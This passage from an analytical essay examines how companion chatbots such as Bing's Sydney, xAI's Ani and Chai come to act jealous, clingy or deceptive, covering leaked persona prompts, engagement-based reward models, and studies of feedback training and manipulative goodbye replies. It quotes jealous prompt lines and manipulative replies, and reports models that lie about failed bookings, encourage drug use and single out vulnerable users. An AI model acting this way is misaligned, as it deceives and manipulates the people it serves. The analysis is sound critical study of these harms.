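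When Roose mentioned that he was married, the chatbot replied that he didn't love his spouse. He answered that he was happily married and that the two of them had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner. "Actually, you're not happily married," the chatbot wrote, and it called the dinner boring. Its only information about the marriage came from Roose, and it contradicted him. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him advice on rakes and then went back to declaring its love.

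This is a plain case of projected jealousy and a false claim about a loved one, and it came from a search assistant. The chatbot had no known instruction to do this. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* mentions that Microsoft had told the chatbot to keep its internal name, "Sydney", secret, but users had got it to reveal its system prompt a few days before Roose's conversation. The prompt included an instruction to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" and contained nothing about love or marriage.

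Microsoft's explanation fits the research that came later. The company wrote that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Three days after the conversation, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session. Roose had spent a long time on secrets, hidden feelings and forbidden wishes, so a confession was a likely continuation. That doesn't make him responsible for the result, since asking a chatbot about its shadow self is not asking for its opinion on one's marriage.

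Later tests by xAI on its chatbot Grok support the idea that harmless-looking instructions can have such effects. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this to a new line in the system prompt that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI then ran experiments to find which instructions had caused the behavior. According to its statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, they included one to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and another to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". The instruction to be engaging sometimes led Grok to ignore its other rules.

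Neither of those two lines mentions Hitler, just as Bing's instructions don't mention marriage. Grok was asked in general terms to be engaging, and the content of its replies came from the conversation. The same may have happened with Bing, but Microsoft did not publish a comparable experiment. The Grok case shows that reading a system prompt isn't enough to tell which line caused a reply. Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word.

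### The instructions for Ani

xAI launched Ani, an animated companion in the Grok app, on 14 July 2025. The character is a 22-year-old woman whose system prompt instructs the model to be jealous. The prompt casts the model as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a committed, codependent relationship, who expects the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". It includes the line "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and describes Ani as possessive of the user and prone to shouting expletives when she feels jealous.

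xAI has published some of Grok's system prompts, but Ani's wording reached the public through other people. Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* traces it to an account called techdevnotes, which posted it on X on the day of the launch. The text also appears in *xAI Ani System Prompt* and, with only small differences, among the app settings that a GitHub user published (cyoungberg, in *Grok Companion Extracted Params*). In August, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's own website was exposing the prompts for Ani and other characters. The copies may share a source, so their agreement proves less than it seems to. But together with the exposure on xAI's website, they make it very likely that the wording is genuine.

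Some of the other instructions conflict with the ones about jealousy. Ani is supposed to talk as though she has just met the user, and also as his devoted girlfriend. If the user is rude, one instruction calls for a cold and distant answer and another for shouted expletives. A language model continues the text without first settling which one applies, so its reply can follow either, depending on the conversation and the random sampling of words.

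The prompt also discourages reminders that Ani is software. It instructs the model to make itself "feel real and three-dimensional" and to talk like a loving girlfriend instead of an assistant. It also instructs the model to avoid asking users whether they are comfortable with a topic, because that "feels unnatural".

One user's experience matches the script closely. For *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, a New York Times report, Conger interviewed a man named Carlos who had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day. He told the chatbot that he was married and no longer wanted their conversations to be intimate. "She just went berserk on me," he said. It swore at him and expressed jealousy. When he tried to reason with it by pointing out that it was an AI companion and this was real life, it reacted as if he had said "the most insulting thing possible".

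That reaction is a plausible continuation of the text. Carlos meant to step outside the story, but the app put his words into the same document as everything else, where they read like a cruel remark in a breakup. Lovers in fiction usually protest when told they aren't real. In August Carlos deleted his chat history, which removed the quarrel from the text the model was continuing.

This is one man's recollection, and xAI did not respond to Conger's questions about the chatbots and their safeguards. There also seems to be no published test of Ani with the jealous lines removed from its prompt, like the one xAI ran on Grok after the antisemitic posts. The Bing case shows that a model can produce similar messages without being told to, but the instruction is still by far the simplest explanation, because the prompt calls for jealousy and swearing and Carlos got both. The instruction is also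 direct evidence that whoever wrote it wanted a character who acted possessively towards users, though not necessarily one who would continue after a user asked it to stop.

### Ani's affection score

Ani also has an "affection system." In *Elon Musk's Grok releases two new 'AI companions,' including an anime girlfriend*, Desmarais describes how the user's choices in conversation can make Ani blush or send a heart. The settings that cyoungberg published call this system a romance meter, which at the time ran from 0 to 100. After an exchange, the app apparently sent the conversation to a language model with instructions to judge the user's approach as a 22-year-old woman would, and to raise or lower the score.

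In the early stage, a greeting earns one point. Opening up about one's life, hardships or dreams earns one to three, and a light romantic comment earns five to ten. Rudeness loses three to eight. Most of these earn a little more in the middle stage, and in the last stage sexual compliments also earn five to ten. Some fan guides give a range of −10 to +15 points per message, but the largest changes in these settings are −14 and +12.

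The score changes the instructions for Ani's voice. Between 0 and 5 points she is to sound sad and "downhearted", and above 75 she becomes open to sexual topics. A rude or new user may therefore hear a dejected voice because their score is low. Ani's jealousy comes from the character's instructions. The scoring rules reward flirting and personal disclosure, but none rewards neglecting other people or deducts points for mentioning a wife.

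A companion chatbot can write clingy lines without being instructed to act jealous. When a Tom's Guide reporter returned to the app for *I tried Grok's new companion feature*, Ani told him that time moved slowly without him. The settings also contain a ready-made greeting for returning users, "just the person I was hoping to see". That is ordinary flattery that a shop assistant might use, but the line about slow time goes further because it suggests that someone was waiting.

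xAI has changed the character since then. By 20 November 2025, a contributor to an online collection of system prompts, thedtvn (2025), had added two versions for Ani and labelled one of them "Old Prompt". The contributor later said that they had leaked from xAI's app. The newer version describes Ani as good at keeping a conversation flowing and as gently guiding it, which sounds much calmer than the launch text. Whether xAI dropped the jealousy altogether remains unclear. An undated fan profile, Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, still calls her "extremely jealous and possessive", but it may simply repeat the original wording. It also notes that users can customise how Ani greets and answers them, so two people may by now be talking to rather different Anis.

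### Characters that users write

On many other companion apps, users write the jealous girlfriend character themselves. Conger notes that this is usual at the smaller companies that allow intimate content. It is also cheap, because one model can play a kind nurse for one user and a vengeful ex-wife for another.

A creator can make a character jealous without using the word. On Chai in 2023, the settings included an opening message and a sample conversation. If the opening message is "Where have you been? Who were you with?", the document begins with a line from a possessive partner. A sample conversation has an even stronger effect, because the model tends to continue the pattern it is given. If the character sulks about a rival in three invented exchanges, it will probably do so again with the real user.

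Creators also struggle with models that don't follow their instructions. *My Alt Tag profile*, a guide to writing such prompts, recommends stating important rules several times. Its anonymous writer repeats the rules about the user's autonomy because the AI "needs consistent reminders" not to take control of the user's own character. The guide also says a cynical character should soften through meaningful experiences, "not because the AI defaulted to romance in message 3". This is a hobbyist's advice, not a measurement, but it suggests some models turn to romance even when the creator has asked for something else.

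User-written characters make responsibility harder to trace. Someone who writes a possessive boyfriend for their own amusement knows the character's instructions. If they publish it, a stranger may find it under a harmless name and never see those instructions. The creator doesn't know who is reading the messages, and the company may not have read the instructions either. When such a character tells a user to stay away from her sister, the creator can say it was fiction, and the company can say it didn't write the character. But the company still chose the model, decided what creators could publish, and in some cases used a reward model to select among candidate replies.

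### What role-play explains

Murray Shanahan and two colleagues gave the best-known version of the role-play account in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character, who can be called "jealous" even if the model feels nothing. In one of their examples, a model plays twenty questions. A human player would think of an object and stick to it, but the model may not have settled on one. If the user asks the model to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies.

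The model generates "They are dead" in much the same way. In the Mara example, sampling again from the same probabilities might have produced "They are safe". The first answer was not a lie in the usual sense, because the model had no belief about the family for it to contradict. It was not a mistaken report either, because the model was not checking what had happened to them.

The evidence fits the account that the jealousy was part of a role. If it was, it should depend on the script, and Ani's behaviour towards Carlos followed hers closely. It should also disappear when the conversation history is deleted, which is presumably why Carlos cleared his. A settled wish to keep him from his wife should survive the deletion and appear in other conversations with the same model, but there is no evidence that it did.

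Bing is harder for this account to explain because its script was for a helpful search assistant. The account works only if the model slipped into another role. It may well have, but a role change could explain almost any behavior, since some story somewhere contains a character who behaves that way. The scale developed by Lu and colleagues reduces this problem. It uses a model's internal activity to show when the model leaves the assistant role, so researchers don't have to infer the change from the strange reply they want to explain.

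Explanations that focus on the role a chatbot is playing can also miss what all the characters on an app have in common. If a company trains its model on romance, or selects replies that keep people chatting, every character may have the same tendencies, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, can appear in any role.

The role-play account offers little reassurance. Shanahan and his colleagues themselves warn that a chatbot which only plays a threatened character could do as much harm as a person who really felt threatened. Someone who believes a false report of a death will be frightened whether or not the model is role-playing. Role-play between people is safe largely because both know it is a game and either can stop it. If one person started to cry, the other would normally stop acting and ask what was wrong. A companion chatbot does so only if its training or instructions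 make that response likely, and Ani's instructions made it less likely.

A user in crisis may also be unable to separate the story from real life. Carlos knew he was talking to software and could delete the chat when it became unpleasant. Someone who hasn't slept for days, or who believes the character has special insight, may take the same words as fact. Such a user may also never say anything that sounds like leaving the story. "Will I see you when I die?" could be the next line of a gothic romance or a sign that someone is about to attempt suicide, and a model trained on fiction is likely to continue the romance.

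## How choosing replies for engagement can favour manipulation

A language model can continue the same conversation kindly or possessively, depending partly on chance. Chai added a reward model to choose among several possible replies. Irvine and colleagues describe this step in the same 2023 paper that covers the training on novels.

### What Chai counted

Chai wanted users to come back, so its preferred measure was retention, the share of new users who are still chatting a set number of days after their first conversation, usually 30. But a retention test takes a month, so the researchers mostly used a quicker measure, mean conversation length, which is the average number of messages that users send per conversation.

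A few very long conversations can distort such an average, so the researchers left out every conversation with more than 100 messages. That made statistical sense, but it meant that their main measure of success excluded the heaviest use, such as the sessions that took over Pierre's days.

The researchers also needed to know which replies kept people chatting. Paying people to judge millions of replies would have been slow and expensive, so they looked at what users did next. They labelled a reply 1, meaning engaging, if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and labelled the last K replies of every conversation 0. Setting K to 2 worked better than 1, and higher values brought no further gain.

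Suppose a woman chats with a character called Leo before going to a party, and Leo sends six replies. With K = 2, the labels in this invented conversation are:

| Leo's reply | Messages she sent afterwards | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks about her job interview | 5 | 1 |
| 2. Tells her the firm would be lucky to have her | 4 | 1 |
| 3. Asks who Tom is | 3 | 1 |
| 4. Complains that she would rather be with Tom | 2 | 1 |
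| 5. Apologises and tells her to enjoy the party | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Wishes her goodnight | 0 | 0 |

The jealous complaint counts as engaging because she wrote back to smooth things over, while the apology and the goodnight count as failures because she then went to her party. The rule scores every ending this way, whether the user was bored, ready for bed or had reached their bus stop. A friendly farewell gets a 0 if the user then leaves, and a reply that delays the user gets a 1 if the delay lasts for two more messages.

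### From labels to the message on the screen

Chai used these labels to train its reward model. For most tests this was a small version of GPT-2, an older language model about a fiftieth the size of the GPT-J model that wrote the replies. It reads the end of a conversation and a possible next reply, and it calculates the probability that the reply would get the label 1:

R(reply) = P(label = 1 | reply, conversation so far)

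With K = 2, this is the predicted chance that the user will send at least two more messages. The reward model received only the last 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the conversation so far, or roughly 200 words. If a user had mentioned a suicide attempt an hour earlier, it would normally not affect the score. The researchers tried doubling the limit, but conversations didn't get any longer, so by their own measure they had no reason to include more.

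The app then used best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot writes N replies to the same message, the reward model scores each one, and the app sends the highest-scoring reply. Chai usually set N to 4. For example, the woman might tell Leo she has to sleep because she starts work early, and the chatbot would write four replies. The scores are again invented.

| Possible reply | Predicted chance of two more messages |
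|---|---|
| "Goodnight, then." | 9% |
| "Sleep well, and good luck tomorrow." | 12% |
| "What time do you start?" | 38% |
| "You always leave when I need you." | 46% |

The app sends the last one, because earlier users tended to write back after similar lines, and she never sees the others.

Selection can also make a rare kind of reply common without changing the chatbot itself. Suppose the chatbot answers a goodbye with a clingy line 10% of the time, and the reward model always scores such lines highest. With four replies to choose from, the chance that at least one is clingy, and so gets sent, is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With sixteen, it is about 81%.

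Chai tried choosing from sixteen possible replies instead of four, and conversations became about 14% longer. The company stayed with four because each extra reply takes computing power and time, and an added delay of one second shortened conversations by about 3%.

### The live tests

Chai tested the system by randomly assigning its users to a chatbot with a reward model or to the same chatbot without one, and usually tracked their conversations for about twelve hours. A reward model trained on 12 million rows of continuation labels (each row is one reply with the conversation before it) raised mean conversation length by about 51%.

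The researchers also tried a different label, which gave a reply a 0 if the user pressed the app's button to regenerate it. The paper calls this a retry. With 12 million rows, this label raised conversation length by only about 21%. In a longer test, they then followed separate groups of new users for thirty days. All figures in the table are relative to a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

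| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The 30.3% rise in retention is relative to the number of users who would have stayed anyway. If 100 out of 1,000 new users would otherwise still have been chatting on day 30, the rise would bring that to about 130. The margins of error for the last two rows overlap, so predicting both events may not have beaten predicting retries alone. The paper is also unfinished, with the letter X in place of several numbers. But the main results come from large random groups and are far bigger than their margins of error, so there is little reason to doubt that the method worked.

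Chai asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars and trained a reward model to pick replies likely to get four. Conversations became only about 1% longer, which is within the margin of error. About 84% of ratings were four stars, so the ratings carried little information. Still, the result fits the suspicion that the replies people like best aren't always the ones that keep them typing.

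### Reasons for writing back

People reply to a chatbot because they are enjoying a story, but also because a character says it is hurt, because they want to correct something false it wrote about their wife, or because they can't bring themselves to stop. The continuation label is 1 in every case. When Bing's chatbot told Kevin Roose that he wasn't happily married, he kept writing, so Chai's rule would have counted that message as engaging. Eliza's message to Pierre, "They are dead", would also have counted as engaging because their conversation continued.

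The retry label helps a little by catching replies that users openly dislike, such as clumsy or insulting ones. It probably catches fewer replies that make users feel guilty, because someone who feels guilty is more likely to apologise than to press a button for a different reply.

Whether a reward model favours manipulative replies depends on how users react to them. If most users found clinginess tiresome and left, training on the same labels would make the reward model score clingy replies lower. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) ran the closest direct test in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They trained a model on conversations between the public and BlenderBot, a research chatbot from Meta, to predict whether the user would reply at all, which is almost exactly Chai's rule with K = 1. BlenderBot then produced 20 possible replies to each message, and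 the researchers kept the highest-scoring one.

The share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly or confrontational ones from 9% to 12.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that some replies may have worked by provoking the user into answering again. Human judges did not prefer the selected replies to BlenderBot's ordinary ones. When the researchers instead chose replies that were likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words, controversial replies fell to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%, and the judges preferred these replies to the ordinary ones.

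The percentages suggest a sample of about 200 replies, so the rise in unfriendly ones is about seven replies and could be chance. The study also didn't count guilt or jealousy. But it shows that a harmless-sounding label can make a chatbot more provocative, and that a different label from the same conversations can have the opposite effect.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure manipulation, and no public evidence shows that Chai's reward model chose any of Eliza's statements to Pierre. Harvard researchers later tested how six companion apps replied to goodbyes and found a comparatively low rate of manipulative replies on Chai. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, though the company had changed its models by then.

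Outside researchers could partly test whether choosing replies for engagement favours manipulation. Chai said it was releasing its models along with the labelled conversations, so a researcher could give a reward model three replies to the same goodbye message, one warm, one neutral and one clingy, and compare their scores. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Training a model on simulated approval

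Best-of-N selection leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. A company can also train the chatbot on its users' reactions, so that the chatbot learns to produce high-scoring replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of this training when some users reward harmful replies.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. It talked with users simulated by a language model, which also rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to produce more replies like those in the highest-rated conversations and fewer like those in the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model. In one of the four settings, users of a therapy-style chatbot wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs. In another,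 users asked the chatbot to book something, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The other two involved advice about risky decisions and questions about politics.

Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging users to take drugs, and the booking chatbot was telling its users that failed bookings had gone through. These replies earned both chatbots better ratings.

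In these first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore reduced the share of such users, whom they call "gameable". The text about each user hinted at their character, for example that they were gullible and overdependent on the chatbot, or independent and made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving everyone else sensible advice, because this earned the best ratings overall. It did so even when the text no longer described the gameable users as gullible, because it could pick up on other differences.

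This is the most worrying result for companion apps because it would be easy to miss. If 2% of users get harmful replies, an auditor who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing none of those affected. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original when Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

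The safeguards the researchers tried did not work reliably. When they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, the therapy chatbot stayed almost as harmful while its scores on standard tests improved. They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but the booking chatbot, which was no longer rewarded for lying, learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by casting doubt on the trip. The therapy chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

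When the researchers had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but the result suggests that asking a model to think about the user's welfare is not a safeguard by itself.

The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers designed the gameable ones to reward harm. The researchers also chose the 2% figure, so it is not an estimate of how many real people would react that way. The simulated users gave approval, while Chai's labels recorded whether people kept writing. None of the four settings involved a jealous or clinging partner. The experiment shows that training on feedback can single out a small vulnerable group if its members reward harmful replies. It does not show whether lonely users of a romance app reward guilt in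 the same way, which would be hard to test ethically.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Later work partly addresses the reliance on simulated users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tested training on real reactions in its general assistant, Meta AI. Users could mark a reply with a heart, and did so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as part of the goal when training the assistant. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts. Role-play, relationship support and companionship were among the uses with the largest gains. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

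The assistant also started saying goodbye for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the worst cases, it answered every unclear message with another goodbye. Han and colleagues had rewarded hearts, which users often gave at the end of a pleasant chat, so farewells became a way to earn one. This makes the argument about Chai more plausible, because it shows how closely a chatbot's habits can follow the quirks of the label. Chai's rule penalised whatever came last in a conversation, so it could have encouraged the opposite habit, clinging.

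Users' ratings can also favour replies that may harm them. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could leave a user with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that weren't their own. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, which risked distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply want to be told what to do, but a company that trained on those ratings would still be rewarding replies that carry these risks.

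OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its chatbot too flattering. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' long-term well-being, treats such flattery as a predictable result of training for short-term approval.

Two further studies, both using simulations, test whether instructions or safety training can prevent the problem. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), language models competed for the attention of simulated social media users. A 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the therapy setting again, among others, and found that prior safety training can reduce or increase the learned harm, depending on how the training environment is set up. A company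 therefore can't assume that a model that starts out safe will stay safe when it trains on user reactions.

### Who pays for a longer conversation

Companies that sell advertising have a reason to want longer conversations, because they can show more adverts. Chai now has a free version with adverts alongside its paid plans. Longer conversations can also lead to subscriptions, though less directly. In Chai's data from 2022, Irvine and colleagues found a spike in conversations of exactly 70 messages, because some free users had used their whole daily allowance on one chat. Someone who wants to continue past that limit is a good candidate for a subscription, so the company can make money from replies that make it hard to stop there.

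Once a user has paid for unlimited messages, each further reply adds to the company's computing bill but brings in no more revenue. The company profits most from subscribers who keep paying but seldom chat. It therefore has an incentive to build a bond strong enough that the user won't cancel, which is a different goal from maximising chat time but not necessarily a healthier one for the user. A user might keep paying out of affection for a character, or because cancelling feels like abandoning someone.

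Heavy use doesn't guarantee a profit either, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company spent enormous sums running its product and earned little, and that it told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. A struggling company may look for ways to get more money out of attached users, but it may also want its free users to chat less.

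Chen and Hiniker (2026) argue in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* that the profit motive already affects how companions behave. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they serve the product by exploiting people's habit of looking after their relationships. The chats are good evidence of what the companions said to these users, but they can't show why the companions said it. A model trained on romance novels might threaten suicide in a breakup scene without any commercial pressure.

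Companies argue that manipulation is bad business because people resent being guilt-tripped and will leave an app that does it. Some evidence supports this. In Chai's thirty-day test, the reward model that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing users back, while the one that avoided unwanted replies hardly lengthened conversations but did twice as well on retention. The Harvard researchers also found that some manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit. A company that looks at a whole month therefore has more reason to treat its users well than one that looks only at a single conversation.

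But retention, like conversation length, can count harmful use as success. It includes users who come back every day because they feel responsible for a character, and users who have tried to stop and failed. Retention is also an average. If a clingy reply annoys most people and keeps only a few, a company that used it on everyone would lose customers. A system that had learned to use it only on those few, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, would avoid that loss. The market probably discourages crude manipulation of the general public, but it gives much less protection to the people most likely to be harmed.

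### What companies disclose about their goals

Chai has been unusually open about what it was trying to increase. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper by its researchers, switched from measuring engagement by conversation length to measuring it by the average time spent per visiting user. The researchers reasoned that good conversations keep people "captivated for longer". That may well be true, but upsetting conversations also hold people's attention for longer.

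Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account. It describes how the company trained the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of "improving user engagement breadth and depth". Breadth is roughly how regularly people use the characters, and depth is how much active users interact with them. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new versions increased engagement in week-long tests, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

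Their main reward model learned from paid annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. They also trained a model to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes, which closely resembles Chai's label. They decided not to train the chatbot directly on such predictions because this invited reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so a model trained on thumbs-up would learn to flatter. They still used the predictions to help choose training examples.

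One version's replies scored unusually well with the reward model trained on user conversations, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had optimised too hard and set a limit for later versions. The limit is a safeguard against a model that learns to exploit its scoring system, but the team introduced it because engagement fell. A check based on engagement would have passed a version that became more manipulative and more engaging at the same time.

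Nie and colleagues describe safety filters and human review. They tracked many features of the replies, including emoji, preachiness and needless refusals, but they don't list guilt, jealousy or pressure to stay among them. They also say the design and methods of Character.AI and Replika "remain opaque", so the two companies that have published their goals may have less to hide than some that haven't.

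Researchers can try to infer a company's goals from its chatbot's replies. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning to real transcripts from companion chatbots. This method calculates which set of rewards would best explain a chatbot's replies. In one tentative result, Replika gave more advice to users who were strongly attached to it. Such an analysis can show that an app treats vulnerable users differently, but not that the company trained it to do so.

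## How often companion apps manipulate users, and what happens when they say goodbye

Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has just said they want to leave, so researchers can see in the text whether the chatbot's reply works against that wish, whatever the company trained its model to do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, is the most thorough study of these exchanges. It combines an audit of six apps with three experiments on about 3,500 US adults.

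The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched stored conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg" (got to go). A farewell appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with a wellness app called Flourish, and in about 12% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier study of loneliness. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in the longest conversations. People who are deeply involved in a chat are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving, which lets the chatbot object before they go.

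### The audit of six apps

In the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. It opened with a question or casual remark and kept up a friendly conversation for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the chatbot's reply. They repeated this 200 times on each app, with a new profile or conversation each time so that nothing carried over. Two researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types, agreeing almost every time.

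PolyBuzz, an app with millions of characters, gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes. Talkie, a similar app, did so 57% of the time, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish never did. The widely quoted average of 37.4% comes from the other five apps, which gave 374 manipulative replies to 1,000 goodbyes. With Flourish included, the average would be 31%. The paper's abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match its counts.

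With 200 replies per app, each rate has a margin of error of up to seven points. PolyBuzz may not really be worse than Talkie, or Replika worse than Character.AI, but the gap between PolyBuzz and Chai is far too large to be chance. The average also weights every app equally, however many people use it.

The table defines the six types. Its last column shows each type as a share of all 1,000 replies from the five apps, converted from the researchers' percentages. The shares add up to slightly more than 37.4% because some replies combined two types.

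| Type | What the reply does | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 12.8% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 7.9% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 7.4% |
| Fear of missing out | Offers something for staying | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 5.8% |
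| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes holding the user back, or implies they need permission to go | "No, you're not going." | 5.0% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user hadn't sent one | A new question on the old topic (invented) | 1.2% |

The most common type is also one of the mildest. A friend might say "You're leaving already?", and few people would call that manipulation. Emotional neglect and restraint are much harder to defend, because they rely on suffering or an obstacle that doesn't exist. A stricter count that included only these two types would cover at most 12.9% of replies to goodbyes, or roughly one in eight.

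The audit didn't compare chatbots with people, so it can't show whether companion apps try harder to prolong a conversation than people do when they text each other. A human friend who asks "already?" usually won't press further, but the researchers recorded only the chatbot's first reply, so they couldn't see whether it let the user go after a second goodbye.

The earlier search found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations, and the audit found that 37.4% of goodbyes got a manipulative reply. Together, these rates suggest that users meet such replies in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The figure would be nearly 19% in long conversations, where half of users say goodbye. These estimates are loose because most of the goodbye rates come from chatbots outside the audit.

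### Whether anyone scripted the replies

The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so De Freitas and colleagues argue that they are part of the apps' default behaviour. That is reasonable, but a default can arise without anyone planning it. The paper states at one point that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, which the audit cannot show. Near the end, the researchers list developers' instructions, optimisation and fine-tuning as possible causes and leave the question open.

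On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters shown on screen, some of which may have been following scripts written by users. Replika is a better test of a company's own choices because its users don't browse characters made by strangers. New Replika profiles still gave manipulative answers to almost a third of goodbyes.

Flourish shows that a companion app can let users say goodbye without manipulating them. It presents itself as a "24/7 Wellness Buddy", belongs to a public benefit corporation (a company with a legally stated social purpose) and, unlike the others, sold no premium extras at the time. The researchers had predicted that it would behave better. But Flourish also plays a wellness coach, while the other apps' characters include a vampire and a girlfriend, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the business model from that of the role.

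Another limitation is that GPT-4o simulated the user. It was told to be friendly and ask follow-up questions, which may have drawn warmer or clingier replies than a bored person would get. The audit was also done before the experiment of 24 May 2025, which used its messages. The companies have had more than eighteen months since then to change their models, so the rates may no longer hold.

### Five replies to a goodbye

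Users could ignore the messages found in the audit, so the researchers tested whether such messages keep people talking. They paid adults $3 each to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They used the results of 1,161 people, whose average age was 42.

When the time was up, each participant chose one of three ready-made goodbyes to send. Jessie replied with either a neutral message wishing them a calm and peaceful day or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. A large button then let participants end the conversation, but they could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They received 17 cents for each extra minute but didn't know this in advance, so money was no reason to stay.

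The table gives the averages for what participants did after Jessie's reply.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
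| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five lines beat the neutral goodbye on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. The experiment did not test the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, although Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that all six worked.

The headline figure, that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×", applies only to the number of messages participants sent after the curiosity hook. They sent 3.60 messages instead of 0.23, which is about 16 times as many. The 14 refers to the increase, since the 3.37 extra messages are between 14 and 15 times 0.23. Participants also stayed in the chat about six times as long and wrote about seven times as many words.

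These ratios look so large mainly because hardly anyone wrote back after the neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the hook added 82 seconds and three or four short messages to a 15-minute conversation. Some of those messages were almost automatic, because participants who wanted to hear the "one more thing" had to reply.

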